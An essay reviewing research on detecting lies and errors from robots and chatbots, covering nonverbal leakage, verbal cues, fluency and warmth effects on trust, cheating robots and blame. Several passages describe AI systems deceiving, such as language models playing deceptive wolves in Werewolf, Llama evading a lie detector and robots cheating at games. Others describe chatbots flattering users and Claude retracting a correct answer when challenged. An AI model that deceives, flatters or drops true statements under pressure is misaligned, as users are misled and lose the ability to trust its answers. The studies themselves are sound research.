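Most signs of lying are weak even in people. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues review research that links lying to cues such as blinking, fidgeting, speech errors and less smiling, but the findings often conflict. They report that Levine analysed a range of cues and found only a higher voice and wider pupils particularly reliable, and that the effects of such cues have tended to weaken over time. Liars with a lot to lose may even speak more smoothly, possibly because they have rehearsed.

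Combinations of signs can work better than single signs. In one study in the review, researchers identified lying with 74.4% accuracy from people's whole-body movement. But the participants wore suits with 17 motion sensors, while a hotel guest only sees someone behind a desk.

People also seem to be little worse at detecting lies without a speaker's face and voice, since Bond and DePaulo's judges did about as well with transcripts as with video. Yet demeanour seems to strongly influence whom people suspect. In the incentives experiment that Sánchez and colleagues describe, seeing the speakers' behaviour made judges less accurate, so they must sometimes have let a speaker's manner override much better evidence.

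*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) mentions two views of why people do badly at catching lies. One is that people rely on behaviour that has little to do with lying. The other is that they mostly rely on the right signs, but these signs are too weak to help much. People might judge a machine with a blank manner slightly more accurately than they judge a person if the first view is correct, and slightly less accurately if the second is.

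An invented example shows how belief could still change. Suppose one in five liars and one in five honest people seem shifty. Listeners believe 45% of the truths and 37% of the lies told by people who seem shifty, and 65% of the truths and 57% of the lies told by everyone else. Overall, they believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies, the same as for the human speaker in the opening example.

If a robot never seemed shifty and listeners otherwise treated it like a person, they would believe 65% of its truths and 57% of its lies. Their accuracy would be 54%, the same as with a person, but they would believe four more of every 100 lies from the robot.

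This assumes that people treat a blank manner as an ordinary, honest one. They might instead find it odd that a speaker never blinks or pauses, and become more suspicious. Finkel and Krämer's participants trusted human speakers more than robots, so a machine's manner isn't always enough to give it an advantage.

### A glance that gives away a secret

People might also miss signs of deception in a robot, perhaps because they don't expect a machine's movements to mean anything. *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues, 2009) tested something close to this with a game in which one player secretly picks one of 14 household objects on a table and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

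The researchers first filmed two pairs of people playing. The person who had picked an object often glanced at it very briefly just before answering a question. The researchers then programmed this glance into two robots, Geminoid, which looks almost human, and Robovie, which has a simple, stylised face. In rounds with the glance, the robot looked at the object for 400 milliseconds before answering two of the first three questions. In the other rounds, it waited just as long without looking at the object.

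Each of the 26 players, all university students in Japan, played eight rounds with one of the robots, four with the glances and four without. Although nobody had told them to watch the robot's eyes, they needed fewer questions (p = 0.04) and less time (p = 0.02) when it glanced at its choice.

When the researchers analysed the robots separately, the glances saved a significant amount of time only with Geminoid (p = 0.05). They had predicted this because they expected people to find a humanlike robot's gaze more meaningful. However, a borderline result for one robot and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the effects differed, especially with so few players.

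Fewer players reported noticing and using the glances with Geminoid than with Robovie, although one sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly reverses this. Players who reported noticing the glances did no better than those who didn't. Several players said they saw Robovie's glances but didn't think they were intentional. Mutlu and colleagues conclude that people read such cues automatically, without being aware of it. This could well be right, but a comparison between subgroups of 26 people could easily miss a real advantage for those who noticed.

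Some experiments on robot deception asked people whether anything about the robot seemed unusual. If people use a robot's behaviour without realising, researchers can't rely on this question, because a player could answer no and still have guessed faster because of the glance.

The benefit of the glances appeared only among the 13 players who owned pets. Mutlu and colleagues suggest that living with an animal makes people more sensitive to nonverbal behaviour, but the study included many comparisons, so this result may be a fluke.

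In a follow-up, 12 people tried to identify which of the 14 objects a robot or a person was glancing at. They were right 40% of the time with Geminoid, 38% with the person and 32% with Robovie. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The differences between the three were not significant, so there is no sign that people have more trouble following a robot's eyes than a person's.

The robots in the game kept a secret but answered the questions truthfully. The glance was also unusually informative because it pointed straight at the answer. An averted gaze is much weaker evidence of whether a person is lying. The experiment therefore shows that people can use leakage from a robot when it is clear and relevant. A lying robot would normally show no such leakage unless its designers added it.

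### A proposal to make robots leak

Esposito and colleagues propose adding it deliberately. Their 2025 paper sets out an experiment but has no participants or results. In the experiment, a student plays Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden row of coloured pegs, with a Furhat robot that comments on each guess. The design has three conditions:

| Condition | What the robot says | How it behaves |
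|---|---|---|
| Calm deception | Praise, even for bad guesses | Steady voice and eye contact |
| Leaked deception | Praise, even for bad guesses | Signs of nervousness |
| Honest control | Accurate feedback | Neutral |

The nervous robot would widen its eyes as if afraid and blink 50% more often. It would raise its pitch slightly on some words, repeat or correct itself, say "uh" and pause for about a third to a half of a second. Students would first see the robot behave neutrally, so they could recognise the change.

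Esposito and colleagues hypothesize that the nervous robot will seem more human and more intentional than the other two, and more transparent than the calm deceiver. They expect students working with it to be more engaged, solve the puzzle in fewer guesses, and trust it more than the calm deceiver but less than the honest robot.

The prediction about trust could easily be wrong. The signs might make the robot seem more honest about its deception, or they might just show students that it is lying. Students might also dislike a nervous robot whatever it says. To separate these possibilities, the experiment would need a fourth condition in which the robot gives honest praise just as nervously.

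The plan also does not measure lie detection directly. It covers trust, transparency, engagement, performance and how human and intentional the robot seems, but students would not say which praise they thought was false. The robot also marks each guess with pegs that show how good it was, so students would have reason to suspect praise for a guess that scores nothing, however calmly the robot gives it.

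If such a robot worked as planned, its signs of lying would be far more reliable than any person's, because it would show them only when it deceived. Students who learned the pattern could become very good at catching its false praise. But this would depend on the designers wanting people to catch it, and a company that used a robot to sell extended warranties would have no reason to make it stutter when it lied.

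### Misreading speed and apologies

A machine's manner can mislead people even when the machine has no face or voice. People associate hesitation with both lying and being unsure. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied how people judge a machine's certainty from its behaviour.

In most of their seven experiments, participants watched another person or a machine make a series of choices, then rated how confident it had seemed in each, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the person or robot chose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both agents' behaviour in the same way, so the two were equally fast and accurate.

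Participants thought an agent was more confident when it answered faster, and this effect was stronger for the robot. They also thought it was more confident when the pattern was easier to see, but only if it chose correctly. This is sensible, since people's own confidence works in much the same way. But participants also rated the machine as more confident than the person in four of the five experiments that asked for these ratings for both:

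| Task | Person's apparent confidence | Machine's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, with humanlike timing | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern, with fast, even timing | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| The same, with no pictures of the agents | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

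In the first four tasks, participants also rated the machine as more trustworthy and competent. There were no significant differences for emotions.

In another experiment, participants made their own choice about the pattern and then received advice from either an algorithm or a person. Both advisers were equally accurate, but when the advice disagreed with their choice, participants changed their minds more often if it came from the algorithm.

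Machines' lack of facial and vocal cues can't explain the difference in these experiments, because participants couldn't see the other person's face or hear their voice either. In news coverage of the research, HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* suggested that people trust AI more because it has no emotion or visible cues. It quoted Colombatto saying that people express confidence through tone of voice, facial expressions and posture, which AI systems often lack. This is a fair description of chatbots.

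Colombatto and Fleming's own explanation is that people expect machines to be accurate at some tasks. They tested this by showing participants two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. The algorithms then performed equally well, but participants rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). They also suggest that people may rely more on such expectations when a machine gives few cues to its confidence.

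None of the agents tried to deceive anyone, so the results concern honest mistakes, but speed could also matter for lies. A person who has to invent an answer may take longer, and a listener may notice. In the experiments with fast, even timing, the agent took about a quarter of a second for every choice, however hard it was, so its speed gave no clue to whether it was right. A machine that answered every question that quickly could appear confident about its false statements as well as its true ones. It is unclear whether people would then believe more of its lies, and they might also believe more of its truths.

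People can also see an admission of guilt where there is none. Mishra showed Anthropic's chatbot Claude an altered version of a well-known optical illusion in which two identical circles appear to differ in size. In this version, one circle really was larger, and Claude correctly said so. When Mishra asked whether it was sure, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size.

Mishra argues that people often share such apologies as proof that they caught a chatbot being sneaky, when the model is only producing the kind of reply that usually follows a complaint. This is one anecdote about one chatbot, but it shows why backing down is a poor sign of lying, because anyone who took Claude's apology as a confession would have rejected a true statement and accepted a false one.

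### Signs of lying in text

Most chatbot users have only the words to judge by. Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying, such as saying "I" less often, giving fewer details of what the speaker saw and heard, and using vaguer and more negative language.

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested these signs on 2,803 short arguments in German and English. In most of the study, each writer chose a statement they strongly believed, such as one about the health benefits of gluten-free bread, and wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite view. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if the writer didn't believe it, whether or not it was true.

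None of the verbal signs correlated significantly with deception in any of the three new collections of text. Some signs did in four older English datasets, but only weakly. Even a correlation of 0.3, about the largest found, would account for only 9% of the variation.

The signs also were not very consistent across datasets. A software score for how authentic the wording sounds was higher for honest texts in two collections of opinions, but higher for deceptive texts in a collection of one-sentence claims and another of people's plans for the week.

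Computer programs that classify texts had similar trouble. Some scored about 0.8 on one of the opinion datasets (1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5) but were near chance on the new collections. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect the programs' earlier successes came from quirks in how researchers had collected the texts.

This conclusion may not extend to lying in general. Arguing for a view you don't hold is a familiar exercise that doesn't require you to invent an experience or remember a false story. The writers also had little at stake. Lies about events could leave more traces, and Pfründer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 3,653 classification models that found an average accuracy of 74.4%. But models can be accurate on one kind of text and fail on another, so the average doesn't show that there are general signs of lying a reader could learn.

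Text written by language models may show different signs of lying than text written by people, or fewer signs. Pfründer and colleagues asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite personal stories so that an automated lie detector would judge a false story true or a true story false. People adjusted features such as the amount of sensory detail in opposite directions for the two goals. The model's versions had more of the features associated with honest writing under both goals.

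If this is typical of models, their false statements may lack the verbal signs that people associate with lying. However, the study used one automated detector, and no people judged which stories were true, so it can't show whether readers would believe the model's versions more.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for signs of lying in 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese between 12 models. In Werewolf, as in Mafia, a small group of secret "wolves" pose as villagers. The main comparison left out players with special powers and covered 1,394 statements by wolves and 1,791 by villagers.

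The wolves used more words expressing certainty, but also more expressing uncertainty, so a reader couldn't identify them just by looking for confident or hesitant language. Their language also seemed more emotional, but almost all of this difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"). When the researchers removed it from their list, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 on their scale. One wolf used the word to call two matching claims "too much of a coincidence", which is a comment on the evidence and needn't express emotion.

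Human raters found clearer differences. Three people scored 392 of the statements without knowing who had made them. They rated wolves higher for defending themselves excessively, trying to appear trustworthy, talking about themselves and using emotional emphasis. The largest difference, for excessive defence, was about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Five language models also guessed whether single statements came from a wolf or a villager, after seeing a few labelled examples. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People usually do worse than this at detecting lies, but the models were identifying roles, and the researchers never checked whether any statement was true. A wolf can say something true, and a villager can honestly make a false accusation. Wolves also know who their teammates are, which could affect what they talk about even when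 they aren't lying.

Another result from the study shows how easily this could mislead. A simple program distinguished villagers from teammates with special powers, such as checking another player's identity, with 89.8% accuracy. Neither group had the wolves' reason to deceive, so the program must have picked up differences in their roles.

The chatbots in *RogueAI* left verbal signs that people missed, since a program that used only their wording found the deceiver far more often than the players did. But both chatbots ran on the same model and played the same kind of game, so those signs might be useless with another chatbot, or with the same one in a different conversation.

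## Fluent and friendly wording

A patient asks a chatbot whether grapefruit juice is safe with a statin, a common type of cholesterol medicine. It isn't safe with some statins, because the juice can raise the drug's level in the blood. One chatbot wrongly replies "Yes, no interaction." Another calls this a great question, remembers that the patient drinks juice at breakfast and explains in a smooth paragraph that there is nothing to worry about. The second answer makes the same mistake and offers no better evidence, but many patients would probably find it easier to believe.

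People may trust machines partly because they treat polished language as a sign of intelligence. *Both humans and AI hallucinate — but not in the same way* (Bentley and Naughtin, 2023) describes a fluency bias, a tendency to favour information that is easy to read. The bias makes some sense with human writers, who find it hard to explain a subject clearly without understanding it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research in which people who mostly used a chatbot were more confident even when they did badly, and several considered it more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

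Friendliness may work differently, because small talk and remembered details can make a machine seem capable of human judgment, which would weaken the negative form of the machine heuristic.

Either effect could lower readers' threshold for believing an answer without reducing their sensitivity. Sensitivity would fall only if the style stopped readers from checking the answer against what they know or looking it up.

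### Polished mistakes about *The Lord of the Rings*

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied both how fluently an AI system wrote and whether its statements about *The Lord of the Rings* were true. Participants first had to pass a test on the subject, so unlike the Japanese pupils who had never heard of Suriname, they had some knowledge to check the answers against.

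According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. That comparison fits two different patterns, so it doesn't establish that people stop noticing mistakes when they read fluent prose. The invented ratings below, on a scale from one to seven, illustrate both patterns.

| | Curt and wrong | Curt and correct | Fluent and wrong | Fluent and correct |
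|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency adds a bonus | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Fluency replaces checking | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

In both rows, the fluent, wrong system gets the same rating as the curt, correct one. In the first, readers still rate correct answers 0.6 points above wrong ones whatever the style, so fluency hasn't weakened their ability to tell the two apart. They like good writing about as much as they like accuracy. In the second, the gap between correct and wrong answers almost disappears when the writing is fluent, so we could fairly say that readers are relying on style instead of checking.

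Curt answers are also a slightly awkward comparison for fluent ones, because they can seem rude or incomplete as well as plain, and readers might rate them lower for that. False beliefs about hobbits are harmless, so participants may have been more forgiving than they would be with medical advice.

### A friendly health assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment on medical advice. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a prompt from a list, and the assistant answered with false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

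Some participants got a conversational assistant and others an impersonal one. According to Digital Trends, the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the impersonal version gave flat replies instantly. Participants found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational version. The slow typing could have made it less credible, since Colombatto and Fleming found that people read fast answers as confident, but any such effect was evidently too weak to cancel out the rest of the conversational style.

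Liao and Sundar argue that the conversational style made people less likely to think of machines as mechanical, incapable of subjective judgment and unable to detect emotions, and that this change led them to trust the assistant more. They assigned the style at random, which is good reason to think it caused the extra trust. The evidence that it did so by changing how people thought of machines is weaker, because people who trusted the assistant for some other reason might also have described it in kinder terms.

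In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar explained the same experiment differently. They wrote that the conversational style raised trust by strengthening the "social presence heuristic", roughly the habit of responding to something that talks like a person as if a person were there. Both explanations could be right, since a machine that seems socially present may also seem to have judgment, but they lead to different predictions. Social presence should raise trust in a chatbot whatever the question, whereas a belief in its judgment should raise trust mainly when the question seems to require judgment.

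Because the assistant gave only false information, the experiment can't show whether friendliness would have raised belief in true health advice by the same amount.

The researchers also varied whether participants got a warning or a way to check the assistant's answer. One group had no way to check it. Another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a button before continuing, and a fourth could click one if they wanted to. The button showed whether evidence backed the answer.

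About half of the people who were free to choose whether to click a button did so. Trust fell only among people who used a button, and the warning icon alone was not enough to lower it. A designer who adds a "check this answer" button without counting the clicks could easily overestimate how much protection it gives.

People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so their lower trust may not be due only to what they found. The group that had to click is a fairer test because people were assigned to it at random. But they were still responding to a correction, and nothing suggests that clicking made them better at recognising the next false claim without help.

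Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate three responses that researchers often treat as one: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it against other sources, and using it in a decision. Liao and Sundar's credibility ratings relate to the first response and their button to the second. Neither measures whether anyone would have used the answer in a decision, such as buying ginger.

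### Warmth and the habit of checking

To study people's decisions, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. For example, a wrong answer might be that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct option was bottlenose dolphins.

Half of the design varied the chatbot's tone. A warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. The facts and links stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of friendliness than one that also changes the typing speed. But it may be a weak test, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

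When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm (p = 0.03), and Yazan and colleagues present this as the effect of warmth on overreliance. But agreement rose by almost the same amount when the chatbot was right, and that increase only just missed significance (p = 0.057). Their statistical models give the following approximate figures for a typical participant, from which we can calculate sensitivity and the response criterion as before.

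| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35% | 53% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Response criterion, c | −0.15 | −0.57 |

Sensitivity barely changes, but the threshold for agreeing with the chatbot drops considerably, as it did in Liu and colleagues' quiz when Claude replaced a human persuader. These figures are rough, partly because the statistical models control for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, and a warm tone could have changed that opinion.

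Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong answers.

It's also unclear whether people checked the warm chatbot less. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, and the warm and neutral groups did not differ significantly. But the estimate is so imprecise that warmth could have cut the odds of opening an ordinary web page by 90% or tripled them, so this is very weak evidence that warmth had no effect.

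Habit seems to have mattered much more. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but they reported their trust after the task, so a smooth experience with the chatbot might have raised it. Opening ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results and taken the wrong options from those results, so a quick search could have led people to the same mistake the chatbot made.

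The paper also cites a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues that points to a loss of skill in detecting errors. Information seemed more credible in a conversation than as static text, such as a Wikipedia article, and people became worse at detecting inaccuracies. If "worse" means only that they caught fewer errors, a lower threshold for believing information could also explain the result.

Yazan and colleagues describe one study in which warmth did not make chatbots more acceptable to users, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

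### Talking and typing

In *Trusting in Machines* (2018), which predates chatbots that run on large language models, Schroeder and Schroeder tested whether the medium of a conversation affects trust. They recruited 304 people on a street corner outside a university in California. Each person asked set questions, such as "Are you my friend?", to Cleverbot, a phone app that had learned its replies from earlier human conversations. People either spoke or typed to it, and it answered either aloud or in text.

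The researchers then told participants they hoped to turn Cleverbot into a personal assistant, and asked which of 12 things they would let it have, including their location, contacts and credit card number. People who had spoken to it chose 6.45 on average, compared with 5.53 for those who had typed. The difference is modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

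People were no more willing to share with an app that spoke than with one that wrote, and did not find it more humanlike, perhaps because the phone's standard voice didn't sound human enough. Schroeder and Schroeder suggest that when people speak, they are in a less controlled frame of mind, so they go with their first inclination, which may be to trust.

If that is right, what people say in a chatty exchange can make them less wary. This effect can't explain the health assistant's advantage, though, because everyone in that experiment chose a ready-made prompt, whichever version of the assistant answered.

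People who had talked to Cleverbot and people who had typed gave similar answers when the researchers asked how much they would trust it with private information. Their choices about what to share are also an imperfect measure of trust, because they only ticked boxes on a form, never handed over a card number, and may have been thinking about convenience as much as trust. Cleverbot also didn't tell them anything they needed to judge as true or false.

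### Trusting a machine for being impersonal or personable

Sundar's research seems to show that people trust machines both for being machinelike and for seeming human. In the travel agent experiment, people who thought highly of machines were more willing to give their card details to a machine than to a person. Liao, Sundar and their colleagues found that people trusted a fact-checker more when its label made algorithms seem objective and precise. Yet people trusted the health assistant more when it behaved less like a machine. In an interview with Penn State, Sundar said that users trusted Wikipedia because anyone could correct its errors, and ChatGPT because they could have a human conversation with it. Being able to converse with ChatGPT has little to do with whether its answers are accurate.

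These findings can be reconciled because the travel agent experiment compared a machine with a person, while the health experiment compared two versions of a machine. Someone could prefer a chatbot to a salesperson because it seems impartial, and still prefer a friendly chatbot to a brusque one. People can also believe both that machines are precise and that they lack judgment. Friendliness might ease the worry about judgment without changing the belief in precision.

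In Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler similarly argues that chatbots have an "objective veneer" but also make people feel heard. Osler says that people tend to trust machines more than they trust other people, which is too general, given how often readers have preferred human reporters and scientists. But her argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a chatbot's friendliness would add to people's trust even if they only thought it was fairly objective.

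Friendliness might also undermine that appearance of objectivity. A chatbot that praises every question could remind people of a salesperson, and a user who notices the flattery might wonder what it is for. But noticing flattery doesn't necessarily destroy trust. In the study by Maier and colleagues, people who discussed donations with chatbots rated them both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human advisers.

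To settle this, researchers could have people and chatbots make the same true and false statements, in either a friendly or an impersonal style. Some statements would concern calculations, and others would require judgment, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. Participants would classify each statement as true or false, then rate how objective and how capable of judgment the speaker seemed.

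If the two sources of trust add together, the friendly chatbot should seem better at judgment and no less objective than the impersonal one, and people should believe it more on both kinds of question. If one source weakens the other, the friendly chatbot should seem less objective, and people should believe it more about symptoms but less about sums. If a friendly style helps human speakers just as much, its effect may have little to do with people's beliefs about machines.

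## When a machine's lie is taken for a mistake

Someone who notices that a machine has said something false still has to decide why it did so. The machine might have lied, it might have a fault, or the people who built or run it might have wanted it to say something false. The explanation affects which of the machine's other statements there is reason to doubt, because a fault could recur in statements of the same kind, while a lie casts doubt on any statement that serves the liar's purpose.

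### A false announcement and a changed hand

In *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. Hart describes three versions of the game in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In one, the robot played 20 rounds by the rules. In another, it declared itself the winner of three rounds it had lost or tied. In the third, it did this and also changed its hand to the winning symbol. A researcher secretly controlled the robot.

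Students mostly took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed hand for cheating. According to Esposito and colleagues, those who only heard the false announcement tended to call it a design flaw, a programming shortcoming or an error in classifying the hands. Those who saw the hand change described the robot as wanting to win and planning how to do it. They also used more active verbs for what the robot did, which the researchers took as a sign that these students credited it with a will.

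The robot that students excused had told the plainer lie. The other robot changed its hand before claiming to have won, so its claim matched the hands on show. The experiment may therefore reveal more about how people judge cheating than about how they judge lying. A false announcement could also be an innocent mistake, with the robot misreading the student's hand. Misreading can't explain the changed hand, because the robot had to read the student's hand correctly to know what would beat it.

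The students who heard only false announcements had some evidence against a fault, because all three announcements favoured the robot. If wins, losses and ties are equally common and a faulty robot misreports rounds at random, only one misreport in three would give the robot a win it hadn't earned, and all three would do so one time in 27. But a student who thought cheating robots were much rarer than faulty ones could still reasonably have blamed a fault.

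In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), students rated both dishonest versions of the game as less fair and honest than the version played by the rules. The honesty rating fell even where most people saw a malfunction, so a low rating doesn't mean that people think a machine lied.

In the whack-a-mole experiment by Vázquez and colleagues, too, players who were more suspicious of the dishonest robot referee agreed more strongly that it was malfunctioning. They had noticed something wrong but may have blamed the wrong cause. When the lamp-like robots celebrated after a false tip, the lie was much harder to mistake for a malfunction.

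A robot's manner may affect whether people think it lied or made a mistake. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 young men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot that sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. These errors reduced trust whether Pepper gestured and nodded or stayed still. But activity in two brain regions rose and became more coordinated only when Pepper was animated. One of those regions helps people work out what others intend. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people see a still robot's error as mechanical but judge an animated robot's error socially. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking, though, and the increase could reflect the effort of following an awkward conversation rather than suspicion about the robot's motives.

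### "It's been programmed"

People can also know that a machine's words are untrue and still not call them deceptive. In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021) had 92 people exercise with the robot Pepper. In one version, it said it was pleased to meet them and excited to work with them. In another, it claimed to share all their preferences about exercise. The researchers then explained why such behaviour might count as deceptive and asked people whether they thought it was.

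Most people said the robot was either not deceptive, or deceptive but acceptable. Only three of the 52 people who met these two versions found the behaviour unacceptable. Those who saw no deception often said Pepper was obviously a robot, that robots can't deceive, or that it was following its program. One person explained, "It's not deception because it's been programmed to do a certain thing".

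The point about Pepper being obviously a robot is fair. If everyone knows that it has no feelings, its claim to be pleased may fool nobody, much as a recorded "thank you" at a self-service checkout fools nobody. The point about programming is much weaker because it would excuse every false statement a robot could make, including those it was programmed to make to deceive customers.

Some participants objected to a more practical pretence, in which Pepper commented on their exercise as though it were monitoring them closely. One complained that the robot had started off friendly but didn't point out when they did an exercise wrong. Knowing that Pepper was a robot didn't help much, since some robots can monitor exercise and people can't tell by looking which ones do.

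In a second study, 121 people watched videos of three versions of Pepper coaching an actor. The overwhelming majority said none was deceptive, although one version closely copied the behaviour from the live sessions. Winkle and colleagues suggest that people are more aware of possible deception when they meet the robot themselves. They may be right, but the two studies also asked different questions. People in the live sessions could answer "deceptive but acceptable", whereas the video viewers had to name a deceptive robot or say there wasn't one. Someone who noticed a harmless pretence might well have chosen "none".

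### Judging a robot in a story

People seem much more willing to accuse a robot of lying when they read about it. For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed answers from the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks for the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement happens to be true.

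The table gives the share of people who answered yes to two of Kneer's questions. The figures for intent are calculated from his statistical model.

| Question | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? (statement false) | 92% | 92% |
| Did Ken lie? (true by accident) | 75% | 64% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive? (statement false) | 83% | 85% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive? (true by accident) | 97% | 78% |

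People also blamed the robot about as much as the human. The only significant difference was that when the statement happened to be true, people were more willing to say that the human meant to deceive.

These results don't contradict the rock-paper-scissors experiment, because Kneer's story tells readers what the robot thinks. Nico's opponents had to work out whether it had misread their hands, while Kneer's readers knew that Ken believed the opposite of what he said. The story also describes a robot that makes its own decisions, which makes it harder to say the robot was only following its program. People appear willing to call a robot's false statement a lie once they accept that the robot knew it was false, but they rarely have that information in a live encounter.

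Someone playing against a robot in a laboratory may also expect a prototype to malfunction, and has to make sense of the falsehood during the game, whereas someone reading a story has time to think and nothing at stake. Kneer calls for experiments with physical robots to test whether his results hold outside a story. He also notes that people's willingness to attribute intentions to machines depends on the context. In other research, people were reluctant to say that an AI system had intended to make a painting, even when they accepted the result as art.

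Video falls between a story and a live encounter, because viewers see what a robot does but nobody tells them what it believes. In the experiment by Ullman and colleagues, a human or robot cheated at Battleship by moving a ship to avoid a hit. The 179 people in the analysis rated how intentional the cheating was, giving the robot 5.29 out of 7 and the human 5.81. They rated the cheating robot slightly more trustworthy than the cheating human (2.36 versus 1.88).

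Ullman and colleagues suggest that people held the robot less accountable for cheating. The evidence for this is weak, because people also trusted the robot more than the human when both played honestly (5.63 versus 5.38), and the drop in trust after cheating wasn't significantly smaller for the robot. People evidently saw the robot's cheating as fairly deliberate, much as the students did when Nico changed its hand.

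### Who gets the blame

A listener who decides that a machine's falsehood was deliberate may blame someone other than the machine. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a robot. The robot lied about the world in one story, hid an ability in another, and pretended to have a feeling in the third. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

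| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Average approval | Said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a widow with Alzheimer's disease that her husband would be home soon | 55% | 23 | 79% |
| Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a rented house | 73% | −75 | 20% |
| Told a co-worker that carrying a couch would leave it sore | 55% | −39 | 75% |

Of the 161 people who read the story about the robot's secret filming, 111 named the property's owner or manager as deceptive, and 16 named the programmer or creator. Rosero and colleagues suggest that in such cases people see the robot as a tool for someone else's deception. A simpler explanation is that people could easily see how a landlord would benefit from a secret recording. The stories differed in too many ways to tell whether hiding an ability generally shifts blame more than lying does.

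Only 55% called the robot's lie to the widow deceptive, compared with the 92% who said that Ken lied, although both stories made clear that the robot knew the truth. Rosero and colleagues asked about deception rather than lying and offered a "not sure" option. The lie was also kind, and many people justified it as a way to prevent harm or spare the widow's feelings. Some people may avoid calling a false statement deceptive because they approve of it. But when asked which behaviour they had judged, only about 64% explicitly mentioned the lie, so some of the others may have judged something else.

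In the couch story, 46 people also mentioned that the robot was programmed or couldn't deceive. Rosero and colleagues report that 62% of the people who saw that robot as programmed didn't consider anyone else in the story deceptive, compared with 43% for the story about the widow. If programming excuses the robot, responsibility ought to pass to whoever programmed it or asked for the program, but many people held nobody responsible.

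An operator might escape some of the blame whether people think the robot made an error or told a lie. Kneer worries that people who blame a robot will blame the humans behind it less than they deserve, and he cites experiments he ran with a colleague that found this.

### When "mistake" is the right verdict

With current chatbots, a mistake is often the best explanation for a single false answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gave a wrong one, when it could have given a partial answer or declined:

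hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

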